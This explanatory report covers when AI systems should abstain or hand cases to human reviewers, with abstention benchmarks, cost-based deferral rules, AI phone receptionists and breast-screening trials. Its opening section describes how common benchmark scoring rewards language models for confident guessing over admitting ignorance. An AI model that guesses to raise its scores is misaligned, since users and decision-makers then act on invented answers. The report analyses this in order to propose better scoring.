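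Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its rubric than an answer with invented facts.

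Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. The usual score ranks the second model higher, 76 to 70, although it made 24 errors and the first made none.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in advance. For a chosen confidence level t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

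p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the cautious model beats the guesser by 70 to 52. At t = 0.9, it costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain. (At t = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, not the 2 printed in the paper.)

The argument is mathematical, so it shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but not how much less models would guess if the scoring changed. *AbstentionBench* provides some supporting evidence. It tested one family of models after each stage of training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* applies a similar idea by rewarding abstention and stating the size of the reward in each prompt.

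An office choosing a model can apply the argument without retraining anything. It should include unanswerable cases in its own test and subtract points for wrong answers, because the top model in a public accuracy table may have got there partly by guessing.

### Measurements from 2026

*AbstentionBench* tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have overtaken. Later results are better on some tests but very uneven.

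*SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that pairs each question with a short passage that may or may not contain the answer. The frontier models wrongly answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the unanswerable questions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrongly answered 28.9% to 51.1% before further training. If 50 of the office's letters each day lacked the necessary information and the same rates applied, a frontier model would answer about four to six of them anyway, and an open-weight model without further training would answer about 14 to 26.

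Extra training on the task helped the open-weight models considerably, reducing both wrong answers to unanswerable questions and needless abstentions. An organisation with enough labelled cases of its own may be able to get similar gains. Accuracy on answerable questions does not measure how well a model abstains when it should. In the study, two of the trained Llama models gave almost the same number of correct answers, but the larger one correctly abstained on 327 more unanswerable questions.

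SQuAD is an old, public dataset, so its questions may have been in some models' training data. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which reports a less reassuring result, gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. The researchers used one version with the correct answer among the choices and another with a wrong answer in its place.

Even when the correct answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The rates were about 6.0% and 6.4% for the two Gemini models and between 36.1% and 48.5% for the Claude models. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, though it should have made abstention much more common. For six of the eight models, the change was too small to rule out chance.

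Astra's abstention rate had the largest increase, from 63.0% on answerable questions to 74.1% on questions with no correct option. If half of the questions had no correct option, only about 54% of its abstentions would fall on those questions, barely more than the 50% expected from abstaining at random. Some abstentions on answerable questions may have been sensible, since the questions were specialised and the model might not have been able to answer them. But a router needs a signal that changes with the evidence, and Astra's abstentions in this test mostly reflected a general tendency to abstain. A model that almost never abstains is no more useful, because it gives the router almost no signal.

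An office should therefore test its own model on pairs of letters. One is a real letter that states when the job ended, and the other is the same letter with that sentence removed. The office should then measure the difference between the model's abstention rates on the two versions. *EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in systems with many AI agents, warns that artificially altered questions may not resemble real requests, so the test should also include letters that caseworkers found insufficient.

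### Checking the answer a language model gives

When the model does answer, the office can look for further signals by asking it to rate its confidence, sampling several answers to the same question, or checking whether the evidence it cites supports its answer.

The easiest way to get a signal is to ask the model for a confidence figure, but the figure is just more text from the model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that such figures are unreliable. *AbstentionBench* describes more encouraging earlier research, in which a suitable prompt could produce probabilities that were better calibrated in larger models. The office can check how reliable its own model's figures are by comparing them with the results on labelled letters, and it can recalibrate them like any other score.

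Sampling means asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Suppose the office asks for a claimant's notice period ten times and gets "two weeks" seven times, "four weeks" twice and "one month" once. The program should first group answers that mean the same thing, so that "two weeks" and "14 days" count as one answer. It can then compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and about 0.80 for this split.

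This would probably have exposed the guesses about Kalai's birthday, because each attempt gave a different date. It would miss an error that the model repeats every time. It also works poorly when the question is faulty. If the office asks when a claimant's second job ended and there was no second job, the model may take the date from the first job and give it ten times out of ten. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a likely wrong answer and an unanswerable question need different signals, so a single threshold on answer uncertainty can't reliably catch both.

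Checking the evidence is often the most useful method when the answer should come from a document. The program can require the model to quote the sentence that supports its answer, then search the document for that exact sentence. The search takes little computation and catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that a real quotation supports the answer. For example, a model might report that a job has ended and correctly quote "your hours will fall to 16 a week". A caseworker or a second model has to catch that error, and the second model can also be wrong.

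A program can also change the evidence and check whether the answer changes. If the program alters the date in the letter and the model still reports the original date, the model probably wasn't reading it from the letter. *Twin Worlds* (2026) bases abstention on a related test of whether the model's output is consistent with the evidence it received.

These checks will reject some correct answers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that models are often right even when the supplied text is insufficient, because they answer from memory. Rejecting such answers would be wasteful for a trivia service, but a benefits decision should rest on the claimant's file, so the office should want to know when a model's answer doesn't.

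| Signal | Catches best | Often misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Cases where the model expresses doubt | Confident errors | Very low |
| Several sampled answers | Unstable guesses | Repeated errors and faulty questions | About ten times the cost of one answer, for ten samples |
| Exact check of a quotation | Invented evidence | Real quotations that do not support the answer | Very low |
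| Review of whether the evidence supports the answer | Answers that go beyond the document | Errors in the document itself | A second model's time, or a caseworker's |

It makes sense for the benefits office to require a quotation for every letter, since software can check it with very little computation. The office could then sample several answers, or have a second model check the quotation, only when the result would lead to a rejection. None of these checks will detect a forged letter or a date that the employer typed incorrectly.

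### A request for a human

The person affected can also signal that the model should not decide. They may know something relevant that the form leaves out, or be unable to use the system at all. This signal requires no estimate of the model's accuracy, but the system has to recognise it and act on it.

Some GP (family doctor) surgeries in England use an automated receptionist called Emma to answer the phone. It asks callers what they need and sends a written request to staff, who decide what to do. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patients' watchdog, found that each surgery using such a system controls how many times a caller must ask for a person before being transferred, and which phrases trigger an immediate transfer. Many surgeries didn't know they could change these settings.

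QuantumLoopAI, the company behind Emma, says callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Dagens PS's *Patienterna lägger på* reports that the company also says the system should pass a call to reception when it cannot understand the request. Callers may still have to ask for a person several times, though some clinicians told Healthwatch Doncaster that once should be enough. That is a sensible default, since a clear request for a human is already the signal, and making callers repeat it mainly frustrates them.

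A system can recognise a caller's words and still fail to understand the caller. Digital Trends' *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, drawing on a BBC interview, describes a 71-year-old woman with fragmented speech after a stroke. When she tried to book an appointment, the AI receptionist, Emma, repeatedly failed to understand her. It also asked her not to use speakerphone, although she could hold the phone with only one hand. She eventually moved to another surgery, and her old one withdrew the system.

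Neither Digital Trends nor The Next Web reports that she asked for a person, and she should not have needed to. The system could transfer the call after two failed attempts. It could also let callers press a key, which doesn't depend on their speech. A surgery can treat other statements as requests for a person too. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that callers who say they have no smartphone or internet would not automatically reach a person, but that a surgery can set the system to transfer them.

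It is hard to tell how common these failures are. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that people mostly contact it when something has gone wrong, and it found some patients who preferred the automated system. QuantumLoopAI says more than 90% of patients report an improvement, but that figure would mean little if it left out the people who hung up.

A surgery's records may not show that its phone system failed a caller. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain who rang because she needed to be seen that day. The system kept repeating itself and could not understand her, then told her to go to an emergency department, and she hung up in tears. The call was recorded as answered in the surgery's figures. If a call ends before the system has passed on a request, the system should record it as unresolved and add the number to a list for staff to ring back.

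Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers that always go straight to a person, which practice managers considered one of their most valuable tools. Few patients know about the list, and some surgeries let them join it only by email or an online form. The journalist Rory Cellan-Jones, in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, describes using an online form to get past the same AI receptionist at his surgery in London. Patients without internet access can't do this, so reception staff should also be able to add a number when a patient asks at the desk or a relative asks for them.

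## Setting the point at which a case leaves the model

A signal gives the router a value for each case, but someone still has to choose the threshold at which a case leaves the model. This means comparing the expected cost to the organisation of the model's errors with the cost of human review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors.

### The cost rule

Let m be the model's error rate on a type of case, h the reviewer's error rate on the same cases, E the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a review. Sending the case away is cheaper when

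m × E > R + h × E.

Dividing both sides by E gives

m > h + R/E.

At the benefits office, a review costs 20 units and an error costs 400, so R/E is 5%. If reviewers never make mistakes, the office should send them claims on which the model is wrong more than 5% of the time, which means bands B, C and D. If reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, the cut-off rises to 9%, and only C and D should go to them. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the cut-off is 15%, and only D should go.

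The table gives the total daily cost of each choice, including the model's errors, the reviews and the reviewers' errors.

| Bands sent to caseworkers | Reviewers never wrong | Reviewers wrong 4% of the time | Reviewers wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,800 | 17,800 | 17,800 |
| D | 12,800 | 13,600 | 14,800 |
| C and D | 10,000 | 12,400 | 16,000 |
| B, C and D | 8,800 | 13,600 | 20,800 |
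| All | 20,000 | 36,000 | 60,000 |

The 12,400 consists of 7,000 for the model's 17.5 errors, 3,000 for 150 reviews and 2,400 for the caseworkers' six errors. The right threshold therefore depends on how well people do on the cases that reach them. An office that assumes its reviewers are perfect will send B, C and D to them. If those reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, its daily total will be 20,800 units, 3,000 more than with no reviewers.

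The version for a perfect reviewer is called Chow's rule, after the researcher who studied print-reading machines. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains the usual form, in which the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, where c is a fixed number giving how bad a rejection is as a fraction of how bad an error is. Here c is 5%, so the model needs a calibrated confidence of at least 95%. Soen and colleagues also use the name "Chow's rule" for the general version that includes the expert's errors, so readers should check which version a paper means.

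Chow's rule also works when reviewers make mistakes, provided the mistakes are equally likely on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove in *Predict Responsibly* that a fixed penalty for rejecting a case is equivalent to passing it to a decision-maker whose loss is the same on every case. The office can add the reviewers' 4% error rate to the 5% for the review and use a penalty of 9%. A fixed penalty stops working if reviewers are much better at some claims than others.

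### Estimating the numbers

The office should measure the reviewers' error rate on the claims it might send them, which are usually harder than average. Suppose reviewers get every claim in band A right but 10% of the others wrong. A random sample of all claims would show an error rate of about 3%. If the office used that figure, it would set its cut-off at 8%, send bands C and D to reviewers, and pay 16,000 units a day. Sending only band D would cost 14,800.

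The office often doesn't need a precise figure for reviewer error. Subtracting 5 percentage points from the model's error rate in each band gives the highest reviewer error rate at which a review is worth its cost: 25% for D, 7% for C and 2% for B. For A the result is negative, so even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the errors. If a small audit shows only that caseworkers are wrong between 4% and 16% of the time, the office can already send D to caseworkers and leave A and B to the model, with only C undecided.

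The cost of an error is harder to agree on, especially when the harm falls on a claimant and the office pays for the review. The office can instead calculate how much it pays for each error that review avoids. If reviewers make no mistakes, it pays about 67 units per avoided error in band D, 167 in C, 286 in B and 2,000 in A. If reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, reviewing band B avoids a net total of only 4.5 errors a day, and avoiding each one costs about 667 units. Managers may be able to judge whether avoiding an error is worth 286 units even if they can't say what a wrong decision costs.

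Any harm from the delay should be added to the cost of a review. If waiting does the average claimant 10 units of harm, the total for each review rises from 20 units to 30, and the cut-off with a perfect reviewer rises from 5% to 7.5%. Band B would then stay with the model. The rule also works only if caseworkers have time for every claim it sends them, so an office with too few staff needs a higher cut-off.

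### When two thresholds are better than one

A model that makes yes-or-no decisions often produces one score, such as the probability that a claim qualifies. Doubtful claims score in the middle, so the range sent to caseworkers has a lower and an upper threshold. Madras and colleagues describe a rule like this, where scores below the lower threshold produce a no, scores above the upper one produce a yes, and cases in between are passed on. If both kinds of error are equally serious and the scores are equally reliable at both ends, the thresholds are symmetrical. With a perfect reviewer they would be 5% and 95%, and a single confidence threshold of 95% would have the same effect.

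Separate thresholds for approval and rejection are useful when one kind of error is worse. Suppose a wrongful approval costs the office 200 units, a wrongful rejection costs 1,000, and a caseworker's review costs 20 and is always correct. The model should approve a claim only if the chance that it doesn't qualify is at most 20/200, or 10%. It should reject a claim only if the chance that it does qualify is at most 20/1,000, or 2%. Claims with between a 2% and 90% chance of qualifying should go to a caseworker.

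A single confidence threshold of 95% would send a claim with a 92% chance of qualifying away from the model, even though approving it has an expected loss of only 16 units. It would also let the model reject a claim with a 4% chance of qualifying, even though rejecting it has an expected loss of 40 units.

Reviewers' mistakes affect the two edges differently. If caseworkers wrongly reject 5% of valid claims and wrongly approve 5% of invalid ones, the model should approve claims with at least about a 71% chance of being valid and reject those with less than about a 3% chance. The upper edge falls a long way because a 5% chance of a 1,000-unit mistake adds an average of 50 units to the cost of reviewing a valid claim. An approve-only rule sets the lower edge at zero, so the model never rejects anyone.

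Separate thresholds for approvals and rejections can also correct for a confidence score that is less reliable for one than the other. If the model is right on 95% of the claims it approves with 95% confidence but only 88% of those it rejects with the same confidence, rejections need a stricter threshold. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, credits Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) with a rule that uses multiple thresholds when a model's estimated probabilities contain errors.

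An office can find good thresholds by trial and error. Madras and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations, kept the one with the lowest loss on half of their test data and evaluated it on the other half. They needed the second half because the best of 1,000 combinations will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

### Learning to defer

No threshold on the model's error rate can give the best result when people are better at some kinds of case than others. Suppose a caseworker can settle many of the claims in band B with a phone call, while band C contains long calculations that people often get wrong.

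| Band | Model's error rate | Caseworkers' error rate | Cut-off for this band | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 6% | Model |
| B | 7% | 1% | 6% | Caseworker |
| C | 12% | 10% | 15% | Model |
| D | 30% | 6% | 11% | Caseworker |

The office should send away B but keep C, even though the model is wrong more often on C. This costs 13,400 units a day, compared with 14,000 for the best single cut-off, which sends away only D.

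Learning to defer extends this table from four bands to any pattern that a model can find in the files. Madras and colleagues, who introduced the term, give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanoma without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if reviews are free, the best router defers to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The rule can also include a review cost that varies from case to case. With that cost included, the benefits office would defer only when the caseworker's chance of being right exceeded the model's by more than five percentage points.

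To learn this rule, the method adds one more output, "defer", to the model's possible answers. Training rewards the model for putting probability on the true answer, and also on "defer" if the expert got the case right. In the ideal result, each answer's output is proportional to its chance of being correct, and the "defer" output is proportional to the expert's chance of being correct.

For instance, a type of claim might have a 70% chance of qualifying, and caseworkers might be right on 90% of such claims. The three quantities are then 0.7 for "approve", 0.3 for "reject" and 0.9 for "defer". Dividing each by their total of 1.9 gives outputs of about 37%, 16% and 47%, so the claim goes to a caseworker. If caseworkers were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be about 44%, 19% and 38%, and the model would approve the claim.

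Training the model and the router together lets a limited model concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag compared this with training separate models to estimate the classifier's and the expert's chances of being right. Joint training helped most when data or the model's capacity was limited. With 2,000 training images, it raised the combined system's accuracy from about 62% to 70% in classifying images of ten kinds of object. In detecting hate speech and offensive language, the two approaches performed almost equally well, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

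Higher accuracy can also cost more than it is worth. In another of their tests, on images labelled by members of the public, a simulated average person was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% but decided only 52% of the images itself, while the separately trained system reached 95.1% and decided 79%. Per 1,000 images, the jointly trained system made about 12 fewer errors and required about 278 more reviews. At the benefits office's prices, the extra reviews would cost 5,560 units and the avoided errors would save 4,800. The training did not include a cost for reviews, so it did not push the router to limit them.

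Madras and colleagues tested what happens when people are unreliable on one group of cases. They simulated a decision-maker with extra information, then reversed 30% of its answers for one group, such as defendants below the average age. This made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The router learned to defer less often on that group, and the best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone. A rule based only on the model's score could not make this adjustment because it did not use the defendant's age.

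### The data a router needs

To train a router in this way, the office needs past claims with three things on record: the information the model would see, the correct decision, and the caseworker's decision. The correct decision is often the hardest to get. A claimant who was wrongly rejected may never have appealed, so the file looks like a correct rejection. If the office treats caseworkers' decisions as the truth, its caseworkers will appear perfect and the router will send them too many claims. The office therefore needs a separate, careful check of at least a sample of past claims.

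Training a router doesn't require a caseworker's decision on every claim. Mozannar and Sontag used a small set of cases with expert decisions to train a model that predicts when the expert will be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the rest. The method requires only a prediction of whether the expert was right, which is easier to make than a prediction of the expert's exact answer. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, since a router trained on some decision-makers may later be used with others.

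These studies mostly used simulated experts whose error rates did not change. Real caseworkers get tired, gain experience and leave. Their error rates may also have been measured on an ordinary mix of claims, and they may do worse on a day filled with difficult ones. An office that starts with a table of error rates by type of claim can update it in an afternoon, while updating a trained router requires new data and new tests.

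### Several experts, budgets and fixed models

Most organisations have several experts who could review a case, and the basic rule is to choose the one with the lowest expected total cost, counting both errors and fees. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study two ways of learning this choice. One trains the model and router together, while the other trains the model first and then treats it as one more expert the router can choose.

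Mao and colleagues study the formula that training minimises in place of the real loss, which is too difficult to minimise directly. Some earlier formulas, including the one from 2020 described above, can miss a perfect combination of model and router even when one exists among the candidates. Mao and colleagues give new formulas that provably avoid this problem under certain conditions. This is a reason to prefer the new formulas, but it guarantees little for an office whose best available combination still makes mistakes.

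Collecting the training data can itself be expensive, because the standard approach asks every expert about every case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each case. Their method picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask for that expert's answer when the routers still under consideration differ strongly in how they rate the expert's suitability for the case. They report the same accuracy as the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the queries. Having three caseworkers each decide the same 5,000 old claims would cost the benefits office 300,000 units. A similar saving would bring that below 120,000, though the result may not carry over to caseworkers. The method reduces queries only during training and does not limit how many cases the finished router sends to people.

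An organisation that buys its model usually can't retrain it, so it needs a router that works with the model as it is. Threshold rules based on the model's own scores are the simplest option, but Soen and colleagues point out that these rules can fail when experts are specialised or the mix of cases changes. Their 2026 method uses two hypothetical versions of the caseload, one weighted towards cases that suit the model and the other towards cases that suit the expert. The router estimates how much more common a case is in one version than in the other and defers when the comparison favours the expert.

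An office can change the share of cases it sends away by moving one cut-off, without retraining the router. It might do so when the price of a review changes or several caseworkers fall ill. In experiments, the method was competitive with common alternatives and held up better when the researchers corrupted the data in various ways. However, a router fitted after the model is trained can't make the model concentrate on the cases the expert tends to get wrong, which is the main advantage of joint training.

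*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of what extra information to give the expert. For example, if the model is wrong 12% of the time on a band C claim, its expected cost is 48 units. A caseworker who is wrong 10% of the time costs 60, including the review, so the model should decide the claim. But if a tax record costs 10 units and cuts the caseworker's error rate to 4%, the caseworker's total cost, including the record, falls to 46, and the claim should go to the caseworker with the record attached.

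The router has to compare experts by the lowest total cost each can achieve with any available source of information. Montreuil and colleagues show that one natural way of training the choices of expert and source together gets this wrong, because an expensive source that nobody would use can still make an expert look costly. They also handle training records in which some of the paid information is missing. Their own method did well on two datasets, but those results are from development data, which researchers normally use while adjusting a method. An independent test on real reviewers would be more convincing.

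### Guaranteeing an error rate

Some organisations begin with a limit on errors instead of a cost. A regulator might require that no more than 3% of automated decisions be wrong. Conformal methods use a sample of cases with known answers to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

The basic version produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The office takes a sample of checked claims that the model did not train on and records the probability the model gave to each correct answer. It then finds a cut-off that about 95% of those correct answers pass, with a small correction for sample size. For a new claim, it keeps every answer whose probability passes the cut-off. This guarantees that the correct answer will be in the set at least 95% of the time.

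The office can then let the model decide a claim when only "approve" or only "reject" remains, and send the claim to a caseworker when both or neither remain. The 95% guarantee applies to all claims taken together, so the model can be wrong on more than 5% of the claims it decides. Suppose 85% of claims leave a single answer. The sets can miss the correct answer on 5% of all claims. If those misses all fell among the 85%, the model's error rate on the claims it decides could be as high as 5/85, or about 5.9%.

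The office can limit that rate directly by testing a proposed threshold on claims that pass it. If it checks 300 such claims and finds six errors, the observed rate is 2%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is almost 4%, so the threshold fails if the maximum allowed rate is 3%. If it finds 60 errors in 3,000 claims, the observed rate is still 2%, but the upper confidence limit is about 2.5%, so the threshold passes.

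An office that tries 20 thresholds may find one that passes by luck. According to Doku, the Learn then Test method deals with this by running a statistical test for each threshold and correcting for the number of tests. Conformal Risk Control, a related method, can limit other quantities, such as the average share of valid claims that the model misses.

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the sample. The basic conformal method requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of old and new cases carries no information. If the government changes the income limit, a threshold set from last month's claims loses its guarantee. Doku cites newer methods that adapt to gradual change, but the office still has to choose one suited to the kind of change it expects.

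A guarantee for the whole caseload can also hide a high error rate in one group. The model could meet a 3% limit with an error rate of 1% on most claims and 20% on claims from self-employed people. Because the limit applies to the average of the claims the model keeps, meeting it does not necessarily minimise cost. If the limit were 3.5%, the benefits office could meet it by sending only band D to reviewers, which leaves an error rate of 3.1%, but the model would still decide band C, where its error rate is 12%. With perfect reviewers, this would cost 12,800 units a day, compared with 8,800 under the cost rule, which sends claims to reviewers as long as each additional claim is worth reviewing.

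### When abstaining does not help

Doku tested whether abstaining reduces errors in systems that rank options, such as films a viewer might like. In a test on 100,000 film ratings, Doku treated predictions based on more past ratings as more trustworthy. The system withheld its least trustworthy predictions, and Doku measured the average error on the rest.

| Predictions withheld | New users, signal from rating counts | Later ratings, signal from rating counts | Later ratings, signal from disagreement among five models |
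|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new users, the main problem was a lack of data, and counting past ratings worked well for deciding which predictions to withhold. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training data, withholding up to 10% of predictions this way helped slightly. Beyond that, the error rose until it was higher than with no predictions withheld. The count doesn't measure whether tastes have changed, so a prediction for a film with thousands of old ratings can still be wrong.

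Setting new thresholds from more recent data did not help. At 15% abstention, the average error was 1.032 with updated thresholds and 1.028 without. The counts still put the predictions in the wrong order, and moving the cut-off can't correct that. Using disagreement among five models as the signal worked much better, and a signal based on how recent the ratings were also reduced the problem. Adding the counts to the recency signal made the problem worse again.

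The differences are small, and the evidence of harm comes from one dataset, with no trial on live users. Still, the same problem could easily arise in a benefits office. A router that leaves common types of claim with the model, because the training data included thousands of them, will keep doing so after the circumstances behind those claims change. The office should therefore test its threshold on claims that arrived after the training data was collected, instead of on a random sample from the training period.

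Accuracy should also be checked at each level of the confidence score. In an early version of Doku's test on online advertising, a hand-made score put cases in the wrong order. Users in the low-confidence group bought something more often than those in the middle group. A simple statistical model using the same information fixed the order.

Even when a confidence score ranks cases correctly, a threshold high enough for acceptable accuracy may leave few cases for the model to decide. On hospital records, accuracy rose steadily with the threshold, but the system had to decline 97% of cases to reach 93% accuracy on the rest.

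## Results where models and specialists share the caseload

The largest tests of a shared caseload come from breast screening, where radiologists read large numbers of X-rays and nearly all of the women are healthy. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's scan independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall her for more tests. A model that could clear the obviously normal scans on its own would remove more than half of this reading, but so far this has happened only in simulations. In the two large live studies described here, one German and one Swedish, a radiologist still read every scan.

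### A simulation with two thresholds

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates dividing a caseload between a model and radiologists, using records from eight German screening sites. The model gives each scan a score from 0 to 1. The simulation counted scans below a lower threshold as normal and scans above an upper threshold as suspicious. For scans in between, it used the radiologist's original decision. The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of scans and tested them on others, including 82,851 from two sites not involved in developing the model.

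The table gives results from those two sites. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans the model correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Shared, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Shared, set to clear more scans | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
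| Shared, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model did worse than a radiologist when it decided every scan, but when the two shared the scans, they found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone. Sharing helped because the model was more accurate than radiologists on the scans it was most confident about, and in the main setting it decided only those. If six women in every 1,000 have a cancer that screening can detect, that setting finds about one more cancer per 6,400 women and raises about ten fewer false alarms per 1,000. The choice among the three shared settings depends on how much worse one considers a missed cancer than a false alarm, as in the cost rule.

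The comparison is with one radiologist, although German screening uses two. The normal process had detected every cancer in the data, so the other reader had already caught the extra cancers the model found. The data also left out interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan was passed as clear. The simulation therefore can't show how many cancers both radiologists and the model would miss. Vara, the company that developed the model, funded the study.

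### Live use in Germany

Vara's software then went into routine use at 12 German sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The study is known as PRAIM, and some of its authors work for Vara.

The software put a "normal" label in the radiologists' worklist on scans that the model rated very unlikely to show cancer. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the model rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists made the final decision in both situations.

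The alert worked well. It appeared for 2,233 scans, and radiologists changed their assessment on 1,077 of them. Of the women whose assessments changed, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected also had cancer, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

The comparison between the groups is less straightforward because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer. Some read the scans labelled "normal" in it and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer lacked a useful zoom function. This left more of the difficult scans in the group without AI, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. They adjusted for the radiologists involved and for the model's label, giving most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

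| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The main result is an adjusted 17.6% increase in cancers found (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment more than doubles the raw increase and changes the recall rate from clearly higher to slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method on simulated data and with a placebo analysis, which found almost no effect, as it should. These checks are reassuring, but a randomised trial would not have needed such a large correction.

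Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled "normal". Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But automatic clearance would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 scans labelled "normal", or about one in 7,700. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed.

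### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI model's score, from 1 to 10, to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The model also helped the radiologists detect cancers. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

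Unlike PRAIM, MASAI assigned women to the two groups at random. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, or 29% more, with 44% less reading work. If the 44% counts only first and second readings, about 88% of the scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

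Interval cancers are a better measure than detected cancers of whether screening misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. They had decided in advance that the AI group's rate could be at most 20% higher. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met this condition.

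AI-supported mammography screening was not shown to reduce interval cancers. The rate was 0.21 per 1,000 lower with AI, or roughly 11 fewer women in a group of 53,000, but the confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* runs from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000. The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

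MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with the model's help can replace two radiologists on most scans. It doesn't show whether the model could replace the remaining radiologist. The trial also can't separate the effects of the routing and the detection aid, since the AI group had both.

### From old scans to live use

In their earlier simulation, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every alert, including the false ones. In live use in PRAIM, radiologists accepted 48%. Rejecting alerts spares healthy women further tests when the alerts are false, but it can also lose cancers that the simulation would have counted as found.

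Old data also may not show whether the model was right when it alone finds a scan suspicious, because the woman had no further tests. In a live study, clinicians can recall such women for tests. A live study can also reveal that new scans differ from the old ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. In a simulation in which the system replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The live scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

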